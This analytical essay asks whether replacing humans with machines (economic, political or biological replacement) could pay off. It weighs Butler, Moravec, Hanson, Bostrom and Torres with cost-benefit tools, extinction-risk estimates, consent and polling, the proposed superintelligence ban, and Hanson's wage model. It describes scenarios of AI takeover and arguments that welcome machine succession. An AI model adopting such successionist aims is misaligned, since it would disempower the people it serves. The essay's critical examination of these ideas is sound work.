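# Could replacing humans with machines be a good investment for humanity?

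## What replacing humans with machines means, and how the question arose

Economists, philosophers and technologists have asked whether humanity could gain by letting machines take over its work, its government or its place on Earth. Such a handover would be an investment in the sense that people would give something up, or run a risk, in return for something larger later. The English writer Samuel Butler raised the idea in 1863, using steam engines and pocket watches as examples. Technologists and their critics were still arguing over it in late 2026.

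The answer depends on what "replacement" means. It could mean that machines run the economy while people live comfortably on the proceeds, or that no people remain. The first might make every living person rich without being a good argument for the second.

### Three kinds of replacement

1. *Economic replacement*: machines do nearly all productive work, while humans live on and may still own things. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a picture of it in *The Age of Robots* (1993). The state taxes robot-run industries, pays the money out as pensions, and lowers the retirement age step by step towards birth, until almost everyone has retired.
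2. *Political replacement*: machines make the decisions that govern society, while humans live on. Ruxandra Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), reports a conversation with a builder at a large AI laboratory who expects a machine, with luck a benevolent one, to rule everybody for good. He did not prefer this outcome, but it beat the one he feared most, in which everybody dies.
3. *Biological replacement*: no humans remain and machines carry on. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) describes such a "postbiological" world, with the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

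Biological replacement entails economic and political replacement, since people who do not exist neither work nor govern. Neither of those entails biological replacement, and neither entails the other. In *The Age of Robots*, machines run every industry but humans keep the vote. Moravec sees no precedent or motive for giving robots suffrage, so humans keep writing the tax laws that support them. In 1863 Butler imagined the reverse, with machines holding supremacy over humans who work harder than ever because somebody has to stoke and mend the machines. These invented scenarios show that both combinations are coherent, but not how likely they are.

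Each kind of replacement therefore needs its own evidence. A warehouse that runs without staff is evidence of economic replacement. Whether people could still tax that warehouse or shut it down depends on the law and on who controls force, which productivity figures don't measure. When Marshall writes in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026) that key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines, the claim is about authority, so a fully automated factory would neither confirm nor refute it. One kind of replacement may well lead to another. People whose work nobody needs could find their vote harder to defend, for example, but showing this would take a separate argument about how voters hold on to power.

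Evidence about the benefits of one kind of replacement also doesn't apply to the other. If automation doubled income per person, that would be a good reason to welcome economic replacement, provided people received the income. Biological replacement would leave no humans to receive it, so anyone who calls it a good investment has to count something else, such as the welfare of the machines or the survival of human culture in them.

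### Separate machines and transformed humans

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, distinguishes two versions of biological replacement in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026). In one, people build new machines from scratch, and the machines displace them the way an invasive species displaces the animals of an island. In the other, humans transform themselves by merging with machines or by "uploading" their minds, which means reproducing the workings of a brain in software. The biological species can end either way. The label "AI successionist" fits only those who want separate machines to inherit the world, and Torres objects to it because many who hope for transformed humans reject successionism and so escape notice.

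Uploading people and building separate machines differ as investments in who benefits. A person who uploads and remains the same person both bears the risk and enjoys the result, much like a patient who chooses dangerous surgery. With separate machines, humans make the sacrifice and other beings benefit. The surgery comparison also fails if an upload is merely a copy, because the original person has died and the benefit goes to a different being with their memories.

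Moravec believed that the person survives. "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. The New Atlantis essay *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes this passage to dispute it. According to the essay, a machine self would think far faster than its human original, never forget anything, and perceive through other senses. The closest comparison it offers is between an adult and the baby that adult once was but no longer remembers. The essay concludes that humans have little basis for judging such a life better than their own.

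That conclusion about judging is stronger than the case against survival. Most people think a baby and the adult it becomes are the same person, and parents give up a great deal for that future adult. A weak memory link therefore does not settle the question of identity, but it makes the size of the gain, which an investor would want to know, very hard to estimate.

Torres also distinguishes the "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans remain alongside transformed humans, from the "replacement view", on which ordinary humans disappear. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because ordinary humans would be useless but still use up resources that their successors could spend on other things. Economic uselessness doesn't by itself imply extinction, so the argument also needs a premise about who holds power and what they want. In *The Age of Robots*, humans contribute nothing to production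 but keep the Earth because their laws reserve it for them. Torres's argument is much stronger if the successors also govern.

Moravec's scenario also suggests that the distinction between the two versions may not last, even if a plan begins with transformed humans. Anyone who wants to become a machine must renounce legal standing as a human, give up the vote and leave the planet. These "ex-humans" receive a severance payment to set up a homestead in space, where they meet "ex-companies", automated divisions whose parent firms have failed. Both groups continually redesign themselves and trade design tips, until it is hard to tell which members used to be human.

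### From Butler's letter to the present

Butler was running sheep in New Zealand when The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". He applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then four years old, to tools. The lever had developed into the machinery of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and the bulky clock of the thirteenth century into the watch. Humans did the selecting by keeping and improving the machines that served them best. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

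Butler then argued that people would probably do well out of it. They would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would be better off tame than they had been wild. Machines would look after people out of self-interest, as a farmer looks after livestock, because they depend on people to feed and repair them and to build new ones. He compared this to people's dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without people would be at least as badly off.

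He ended by calling for war to the death on every machine. He took any objection that such a war was no longer possible as proof that the servitude had already begun.

Butler reworked the letter for a London paper in 1865, and again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator comes upon a country that destroyed most of its machines long ago. Three chapters give the treatise that led to the destruction, and it sets the two sides of the argument closer together than the letter did. The treatise's author expects most people to accept any arrangement that feeds and clothes them better at a lower price, and he explains why it would be foolish to envy machines that provided these benefits. He then rejects this reasoning because he shrinks in horror from the idea that his race could ever be surpassed. He does not dispute the material benefits, but he refuses to let them decide the matter.

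Butler's machine chapters do not amount to a forecast. Reviewers took them for a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied in the preface to his second edition. He called them an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" that would most naturally be aimed at a different book, which he declined to name. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, nevertheless later cited *Erewhon* when he wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

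The cheerful half of Butler's account depends on the premise that machines will treat people kindly as long as they need them. Butler himself recognized that this need would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. He thought that prospect was very far off and treated it as comedy, joking about the courtship of steam engines.

*Mind Children* drops Butler's premise that machines would have a use for humans, as a farmer does for his animals. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that humans pass on much of what they know outside their genes, in libraries and, increasingly, in computers. This culture still needed human bodies to maintain it, but machines did more of that work every year. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job".

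Yet Moravec was enthusiastic, and at one point he used the language of investment. He thought humans can choose goals and pursue them, "absorbing losses in the short term for greater benefits further ahead". An ordinary saver does this too, but expects to be there when the benefits arrive, or expects their children to be. Moravec's reasoning works the same way only if the machines really are progeny, in a sense that would make their good fortune a return to the humans who made way for them.

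In Moravec's 1993 essay, existing people fare better and get the long retirement described above. But even there, they seem to have less control than their right to vote suggests. Companies compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology, and end up steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters whose wishes were planted by machines have been partly replaced politically, even if they choose freely among those wishes and no law has changed.

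Both strands continue today. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace the species. The post left open what would happen to the bootloader afterward. Torres contrasts the post with plans for people to live on but hand all power to trustworthy machines.

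### The tools of an appraisal

Evaluating any of these proposals as an investment requires methods from economics. The basic one is cost-benefit analysis, which involves listing the effects of each option, converting them to a common unit, and adding them up. The British government's manual for this is the Green Book. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) describes appraisal as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options.

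Suppose a town considers driverless buses. Passengers would gain £10 million, the vehicles would cost £4 million, and the drivers would lose £3 million after allowing for what they earn elsewhere, leaving a net gain of £3 million. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of an accident that costs £20 million, that risk counts as £2 million on average. The net gain is then £1 million, so the project still passes. It passes even if nobody compensates the drivers, who would then be £3 million worse off.

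Costs and benefits seldom fall in the same year, so analysts convert later sums to a *present value*. A benefit $B$ that arrives in $t$ years is worth

$$\frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

today, where $r$ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits lose weight. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* uses 3.5% for the first thirty years. At that rate £100 in thirty years is worth about £36 now.

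Where does 3.5% come from? The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* sets out the formula that the Treasury has used:

$$r = \delta + \mu g + L$$

Here $\delta$ is plain impatience, at 0.5%. The growth rate of consumption per person, $g$, is 2%, and $\mu$, set at 1, measures how much less an extra pound matters to richer people. The term $L$ adds 1% for catastrophes that might wipe out the benefit.

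People dispute these numbers, and the disputes matter over long periods. In *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, the research centre CETEx argues for setting $\delta$ to zero, because any higher value favours present people over future ones, which it considers hard to justify morally. That change alone raises the present value of the £100 from £36 to £41. *Circular A-4* (2025) reports that US guidance in 2023 cut the central rate from 3% to 2% and dropped an alternative rate of 7% based on the return to capital. The White House budget office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). £100 received in thirty years is worth £55 today at a rate of 2% and £13 at 7%.

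Two terms of the British formula need special care here. The first is $L$, for which the guidance gives the example of natural disasters with no direct connection to the project. A risk of extinction that the project itself creates belongs among the project's costs, and an analyst who also raised $L$ to allow for it would count it twice. The second is the growth term. If machines raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the formula would give a discount rate of 11.5%, and £100 in thirty years would be valued at less than £4 today. That is a sensible way to value one more pound in a very rich world, but a bad way to value the change that made the world rich. For a change that large, it is better to work out how well off people are in each year under each option and compare those totals directly.

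Doing so requires a rule that turns consumption into welfare, or "utility". The usual rule has one parameter, *utility curvature*, written γ, which plays the same part as $\mu$ in the Treasury's formula:

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

When γ equals 1, the logarithm of $c$ replaces this expression. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses value. Someone who consumes twice as much as a neighbour gets half as much value from an extra pound if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

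The value of γ has a large effect on what a machine economy could be worth. If consumption c starts at 1 and γ is 2, utility is $-1/c$, and doubling consumption raises it from −1 to −0.5. All further growth can add at most another 0.5, so a thousandfold rise in consumption is worth only about twice as much as the first doubling. If γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, and the same thousandfold rise is worth about ten times as much as the first doubling. Two economists who agree on every fact about the machines can therefore disagree about how much risk the wealth would justify. Some models apply the same kind of curvature to extra years of life.

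The last tool is the distinction between income from wages and income from ownership, which Moravec's scenario depends on. He observed that an employer can replace a worker with something more efficient, but under existing law an owner stays an owner until he sells. For example, ten households might have a total income of £100,000. Each earns £6,000 in wages, and one also owns all the capital, which pays £40,000. The *labour share*, the fraction of total income that employers pay as wages, is 60%. If machines take over all the work and total income triples to £300,000, average income rises from £10,000 to £30,000, but the labour share falls to zero and nine of the ten households have no income.

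Moravec took this to an extreme he called ridiculous, in which robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody outside the industries can afford. As a remedy, he cited an early 1980s proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own the automated industries. If the ten households held equal shares, each would receive £30,000 a year from the same machines.

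## Choosing the comparison and deciding whose gains count

The ten households with equal shares in the machines each go from £10,000 a year to £30,000. Suppose the change took 35 years and incomes would have grown by 2% a year without it. Each household would have reached about £20,000 anyway, so the machines added only £10,000 a year. The future against which an appraiser compares a proposal is called its *baseline*. Comparing the households with their own past instead would double the estimated benefit to £20,000.

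Deciding who counts can matter even more. People have *standing* in an appraisal if their gains and losses are counted. An appraiser can turn a failing proposal into a passing one by leaving out people not yet born or including the machines, even though the facts are the same.

### A sample proposal

An invented case makes it easier to see how much depends on these two choices. Its numbers are round, and they stay fixed:

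- Machines take over nearly all work, and consumption per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%.
- At the start there is a one-time 10% risk that every human dies.
- In one version, mortality stays at 1% a year. In the other, medicine developed by the machines halves it to 0.5%.

If the gamble succeeds, the result is economic replacement, and after thirty years people consume about 17 times as much as today, compared with 1.8 times at 2% growth. If it fails, no humans remain, and the machines may or may not keep operating.

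The 10% lies within the range of published guesses, though it is not a forecast. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gathers estimates of the danger from AI that range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to the 10–25% that heads of AI companies have mentioned. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. A spread this wide means nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk.

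### The future without the proposal

The serious candidates for the baseline are a world without advanced AI, a world where AI stays under human direction, and a world where the same project starts later.

As the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, no "risk-free baseline" exists. If people forgo superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses them at nearly everything, about 170,000 of them will still die every day, and other technologies will still threaten the species. Excluding AI's contribution, the estimates above put the risk of extinction by 2100 at roughly 2% (Metaculus) or 7% (Ord). Even if machines removed all of that risk, the 10% risk in the sample proposal would mean they had added more than they removed by 2100. Over several centuries they could reduce risk overall, because the background risk keeps accumulating while the 10%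 is incurred only once.

In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson questions another assumption about this baseline, that people would stay much as they are. He asks readers to suppose that humanity somehow permanently prevents any AI that might take control of civilization, while people go on competing and growing for millions of years. He expects their descendants to change their bodies, brains and values radically, and perhaps soon. With longer lives, more generations would be alive at once, and the later ones, being richer and more capable, would tend to win conflicts with the earlier ones. Present-day people would then lose control of the future even if no machine took it.

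Hanson's point usefully corrects any appraisal that blames machines for the loss of everything people now value, since some of that would disappear anyway. But one reader replied to him that the fear was that people or their children would be slaughtered, or left to starve, as collateral damage of another species' expansion, not that a more effective species would peacefully succeed them. The gradual drift in Hanson's exercise need not involve slaughter or starvation. In the sample proposal, his argument reduces the value of what extinction would destroy in the far future, but it doesn't reduce the 10% chance that everyone now alive dies.

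Hanson's exercise also excludes only AIs that might take control, so it still allows powerful AI that people direct, which is the strongest alternative to replacement. If an appraiser compares replacement only with a world without AI, replacement gets credit for every benefit of AI, including cures and growth that AI tools could have delivered.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI under human direction would bring 6% annual growth and a 1% risk of extinction. After thirty years people would consume 5.7 times as much as today. The sample proposal makes the survivors almost ten times richer than they would be in a safe world without advanced AI, and adds 10 percentage points of extinction risk. Compared with AI under human direction, it makes them only three times richer and still adds 9 points.

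A defender of replacement could reply that 6% is too generous. Having people check and approve what machines do would slow the machines down, and companies or countries that dropped the checks would pull ahead. AI could also still do harm under human direction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. These are reasons to lower the growth figure or raise the risk figure for AI as a tool, but not to leave that option out of the comparison.

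A delayed start gives up less than a permanent ban. If people waited ten years and used the time to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, the survivors' consumption in year thirty would be about 8 times today's level instead of 17 times. Starting now can therefore be better than never starting but worse than starting later. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and then adds later launch dates.

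The right baseline also depends on who is choosing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take global coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If one company stopped alone, its competitors would go ahead, so its baseline would already include most of the danger and its own contribution would look small. Every company can reason this way, and each then takes as given a risk that they are creating together. Whether replacement is a good investment *for humanity* concerns what people could do together, so the baseline should be a future they could bring about together.

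### Who has standing

People who argue about AI often leave their value judgments unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The guests left about 9% of their factual premises unstated, compared with 42.5% of their premises about what is desirable. On extinction, however, they disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes rather than values. LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Anyone arguing for biological replacement has to reject that premise, and so has to state whose welfare they are counting.

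There are four common answers:

1. *People alive now*, of whom there are about eight billion.
2. *All future humans*, including those who will exist only if the species survives.
3. *All minds*, which means every being with a welfare of its own. Animals would count, and so would machines if they can feel anything.
4. *Humanity as a lineage*. On this answer the important thing is that something handed down from generation to generation continues, whatever individuals gain or lose.

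The lineage answer could include machines. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will be our descendants. He says people are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, law and a love of liberty because they want AIs that can share their world, and that these AIs will tend to pass the same features on when they help to build better ones. The first claim is plausible for systems that have to please human customers. The second is a forecast about many generations of redesign by machines that may have no human customers left. Hanson expects human values to drift "without obvious limits" even if AI never takes over. He does list laughter, love and law among the things that last, but so far they have lasted only in beings with human bodies and childhoods.

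Whether to count the gains of present or future people depends on a disputed question in moral philosophy. The *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. The *impersonal view* counts the welfare of everyone who ever lives, including those who exist only because of the choice. Bostrom uses a narrower form of the person-affecting view that covers only existing people, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. His results therefore cannot show that a launch would be good for humanity over its whole future.

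The best reason for the person-affecting view is that a benefit has to benefit somebody. A couple who decide against having a child have not deprived that child of anything, because the child never exists. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the absence of later generations does not harm anyone further.

The best objection to the person-affecting view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different child. A machine economy growing at 10% a year would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Within a century or so, hardly anyone alive would also have existed under the baseline. Suppose a policy makes people rich now and gives everyone in 2200 a short and painful life that is still just worth living. Those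 people would not have existed under any other policy, so it has not made them worse off. On the person-affecting view, the policy harmed no one, although most people would say that it was wrong.

The impersonal view handles this case easily because it compares the lives in the two futures regardless of who lives them. It also explains why many people think extinction would be worse than the deaths alone.

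The main weakness of the impersonal view is that future generations can outweigh everyone alive today. Suppose a thousand more generations could follow, each as big as the present one. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save ten generations of lives on average, which is more than the lives of everyone now living. Bostrom recalls showing in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on this view if they made extinction less likely, though everyone alive today might die waiting for cures that their descendants would enjoy. Because the view only adds up welfare, it would also favour replacing humans with machines if machines have welfare and the same resources could support many more happy machines than happy humans.

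### Four verdicts on the sample proposal

For people alive now, whether the investment is good depends heavily on whether it lowers mortality. A constant death rate of 1% a year keeps the comparison simple. It implies an average of 100 more years of life, far more than people really have, because it ignores ageing. If mortality doesn't change, the 10% risk cuts that average to 90 years, and higher consumption has to make up for the ten lost years. It might be enough for someone who would benefit greatly from being rich, but not for someone who already has most of what they want. If mortality halves, survivors can expect 200 more years, and a 90% chance of that averages 180. Living people then gain on length of life alone, unless they value later years much less than earlier ones.

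Counting all future humans makes the proposal look much worse. At 2% annual growth, consumption would take about 144 years to reach the level that the machine economy reaches in thirty. If growth eventually meets a limit, the proposal mostly brings wealth forward, whereas extinction would take away everything later generations could have had. Better medicine might also arrive later without that risk. An appraiser who counts future people would therefore normally reject both versions of the proposal. The exception is when the baseline has serious dangers of its own that the machines would permanently remove. Anyone defending the proposal on behalf of future people needs to show that such dangers exist.

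If all minds count, the sample proposal leaves out the most important information, which is whether the machines would be happy, suffer or feel nothing. If the gamble fails and every human dies, but happy machines carry on in large numbers, the outcome could still be better in total than human survival. If the machines feel nothing, extinction is about as bad as it is for someone who counts only humans. Even if the gamble succeeds, an economy run by machines that suffer would be a disaster on this view, however rich the humans were.

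Consumption and mortality hardly matter to someone who cares about humanity as a lineage. If only biological descendants continue the line, the proposal risks ending it for benefits that do nothing to preserve it. If Hanson's machine descendants also count, the line may survive even if the gamble fails. But on this second view alone, killing eight billion people would be no loss as long as their descendants survived, so anyone who holds it presumably also wants to give living people some weight.

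### Tests that rely on compensation

Economists have two standard tests that might seem to avoid these disputes. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement*, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be ahead, even if they never pay the compensation.

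The town's driverless buses pass the Pareto test only if someone compensates the drivers, but they pass the Kaldor-Hicks test either way. Most cost-benefit analysis uses the Kaldor-Hicks test because almost every project hurts somebody, and under the Pareto test any of those people could block it.

Neither test works well when the losers may be dead. Fire insurance can compensate losers because most houses don't burn down in the same year, so their owners' premiums cover the losses of the others. If the sample gamble fails, everyone loses and there are no winners to pay compensation.

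Could the builders pay people beforehand? Miners, for example, accept some danger in return for higher wages. That is reasonable for small risks, but for a 10% chance of death no payment may be large enough. With a utility curvature of 2 and consumption starting at 1, even unlimited wealth adds only 1 unit of utility. Suppose that being alive at today's consumption is worth $V$ units more than being dead. The best conceivable payment then gives them a 90% chance of $V + 1$, and they should refuse it if

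$$0.9\,(V+1) < V$$

which is true whenever $V$ is greater than 9. Nobody could compensate such a person even with unlimited money.

Where a price exists, it depends on who has to pay whom. If people have a right not to bear the risk, the builders must pay them to accept it. But if the builders have a right to go ahead, people must pay them to stop, and can offer no more than they own. A villager with savings of £200 might demand £100,000 to accept the risk but could offer at most £200 to prevent it. The Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't settle who holds the right, so the same project can pass or fail depending on who the appraiser assumes holds it.

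The gamble could in principle pass the Pareto test beforehand, if all eight billion people expected to gain from it. Some would agree to it because they put the risk below 0.01%, as LeCun does, and others because they put it at 20% but longed for a cure for ageing. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the gamble was good, since at least some of their beliefs about the risk must be false.

Both tests also fail when the choice changes who exists. They compare each person's position under the proposal with the same person's position under the baseline, but people conceived later would have only one of the two. If the gamble ends in extinction, the tests don't count the later generations who never exist as losers. If it leads to a miserable 23rd century, they don't count the people living then either. To count these losses, an appraiser has to take the impersonal view and decide what makes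 one whole population better than another, which is the kind of judgment the compensation tests were meant to avoid.

### Who may take the risk

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide about risky surgery. A patient normally consents to his own operation, but in the sample proposal, whoever decides also decides for those who refuse, children too young to answer and people not yet born. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what risk a "benevolent social planner" would tolerate in return for faster growth. This helps determine whether a gamble would be good for people on average, but no such planner exists, and people may not have agreed to a gamble that is good for them.

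Societies impose some risks, such as those from cars and power stations, on people who object. But these risks are small for each person, and those who bear them can usually vote to tighten the rules after an accident. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A person would have to take about three million flights to run the 10% risk in the sample proposal. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to ask for safety, so the 94% might fall if the question also offered a much longer life, but the gap between the two risks is enormous.

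A defender of the gamble can similarly complain that people who are old or gravely ill never agreed to a delay that might deprive them of a cure. An appraisal should count that loss. Still, people can end a delay that proves to be a mistake, but they can't reverse extinction. Delay also leaves the sick with a disease they already have, while going ahead exposes everyone to a new danger.

American surveys show little support for developing superhuman AI under current conditions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 64% said that people should either never develop it or do so only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Most respondents considered possible human extinction (66%) and machines replacing human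 decision-making (65%) good reasons not to develop it, but 58% also considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to do so.

The institute campaigns on this issue, and it told respondents in its questionnaire that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But polls by organizations that don't campaign on the issue also found that people were cautious. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) also suggests that many people would not support an outright ban, since almost half of its respondents disagreed that creating AI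 would be wrong regardless of the benefits.

People who said they want AI to be safe did not say whether they would accept the sample proposal's 10% risk of extinction in return for great wealth and a doubled lifespan. Many may not have thought about it much. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The surveys are good evidence that the American public has not consented to such a gamble, but much weaker evidence of what people would choose after hearing the odds and the benefits. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population.

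A 2025 statement, quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely. Requiring both makes sense because scientists can say how large a risk is but have no special authority to accept it for others, and the public can't give informed consent to a risk that nobody has assessed. The statement doesn't specify how much buy-in is enough or whether it has to come from every country.

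Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In the terms used above, the bill would mean "never" for superintelligence and a delayed start for other advanced AI.

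Whether the bill also leaves room for AI as a tool depends on how it defines the systems it bans. According to the summary that its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that would ban a very capable assistant even if it always followed instructions. The bill separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to the danger that replacement poses.

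People can support the bill without believing that the gamble would turn out badly on average. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it while saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. He objected that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A larger expected benefit would not answer this objection, because it is about who has the right to take the risk.

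Sanders's argument is about authority too. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he says that people throughout the world, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. A permanent ban is somewhat in tension with that principle because people might one day want to build superintelligence, although a later Congress could repeal the ban. The bill also directs the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Without them, a U.S. ban would leave the decision to companies and governments elsewhere, and Americans would still share the risk.

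## Forecasting human income once machines do the work

The sample proposal raises the growth of average consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year. But as the ten households showed, an average can triple while most people lose their income. Forecasting what particular people would receive therefore requires separate forecasts of wages and of returns on ownership, such as dividends, interest and rent. Pensions and benefits come out of somebody's wages or returns, so they only redistribute income.

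Machines that can do any job affect wages and investment returns differently, because they compete with workers and earn income for their owners. The economist Philip Trammell observes that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers the share that goes to workers. Wages rise or fall depending on which change is larger. If output per person rises tenfold, the average wage doubles when the workers' share falls from 60% to 12%, but halves when it falls to 3%.

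### Hanson: wages follow the price of computers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, set out an early formal model of an economy in which machines can replace workers. Its production equation is

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}M^{c}$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ is the general level of technology, $L$ is labour, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With $a$ at 0.25, for example, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output.

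The inputs multiply each other, so more of one makes the others more productive. An office worker with a better computer gets more done, and employers will pay more for an extra worker. In this sense ordinary computers complement labour. To let machines also substitute for labour, Hanson splits it into two groups:

$$L = H + U$$

Here $H$ is human workers and $U$ is machines intelligent enough to do a human's job. Because the two are added together, one more machine worker affects human wages exactly as one more human worker would.

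At first these machine workers cost too much, and nobody builds any. Competition makes employers pay what one more worker adds to output, which is $aY/H$, so wages rise in step with output per person. Meanwhile computers keep getting cheaper. Eventually a machine worker costs no more than a human earns, and investors start to build them. They continue until the wage only just covers the cost of owning one:

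$$\text{wage} = (r + d)\,P$$

$P$ is the price of a computer, $r$ is the interest rate, and $d$ is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. A computer's owner has to earn enough to cover interest on the purchase and the machine's loss of value as cheaper ones arrive. If $r$ and $d$ stay constant, the wage halves every time computer prices halve. The wage can fall below what a human needs to live on if machines cost less than that to keep running.

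Output, on the other hand, grows much faster. Hanson's formula for steady growth is

$$g = \frac{g_A + a\,g_H + c\,d}{1-b-c}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth of general technology (1% a year in his example) and $g_H$ is the growth of the human population (1.5%). He sets $a$ at 0.25, $b$ at 0.5 and $c$ at 0.02, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes $d$ about 35%. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

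Once machines can do all the work, labour's exponent of 0.25 shifts from humans, whose numbers grow slowly, to computers, whose prices fall rapidly. In the formula, $a$ becomes 0 and $c$ becomes 0.27, so output grows by (1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ 0.23, or about 45% a year, and doubles every 18 months.

These figures are illustrations, and small changes in the assumptions can have large effects. In one variation, Hanson lets technology improve with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 leaves no steady growth rate. He also cited his own projection, based on past growth, of a shift to doubling times of one or two years around 2025. He considered that date very uncertain, and the year passed without such a shift.

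Machines take over jobs gradually, so Hanson also ranked jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them. Machines start with the jobs where the human advantage is smallest and work upwards. Suppose the advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of the ranking as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. Output per person would more than double. But humans would have only a third as many types of job left, and their share of output would also fall to a third of what it was, so wages would be about a quarter lower. Wages could keep rising only if the human advantage grew without limit towards the top of the ranking.

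Humans can still become very rich in this model if they own capital, which includes the machine workers. If they hold a fixed share of it, their income grows as fast as the economy. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan summed up Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon expected people to keep getting richer, whereas Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold them near subsistence.

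But a family must save to keep a fixed share. If it spends all its returns, it will have the same machines next year, but they will be a smaller fraction of a much larger total. With a return of 50% and growth of 45%, the family would have to reinvest nine-tenths of its income to keep its share.

Wages also recover if people insist on human labour for some things. Hanson's example is the status value of being served by a real person. If such services keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. By his numbers, wages would halve over about two years as people crowded into the human-only jobs, then grow by roughly 30% a year, whereas without those jobs they would collapse.

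### Restrepo: wages follow the cost of copying a worker

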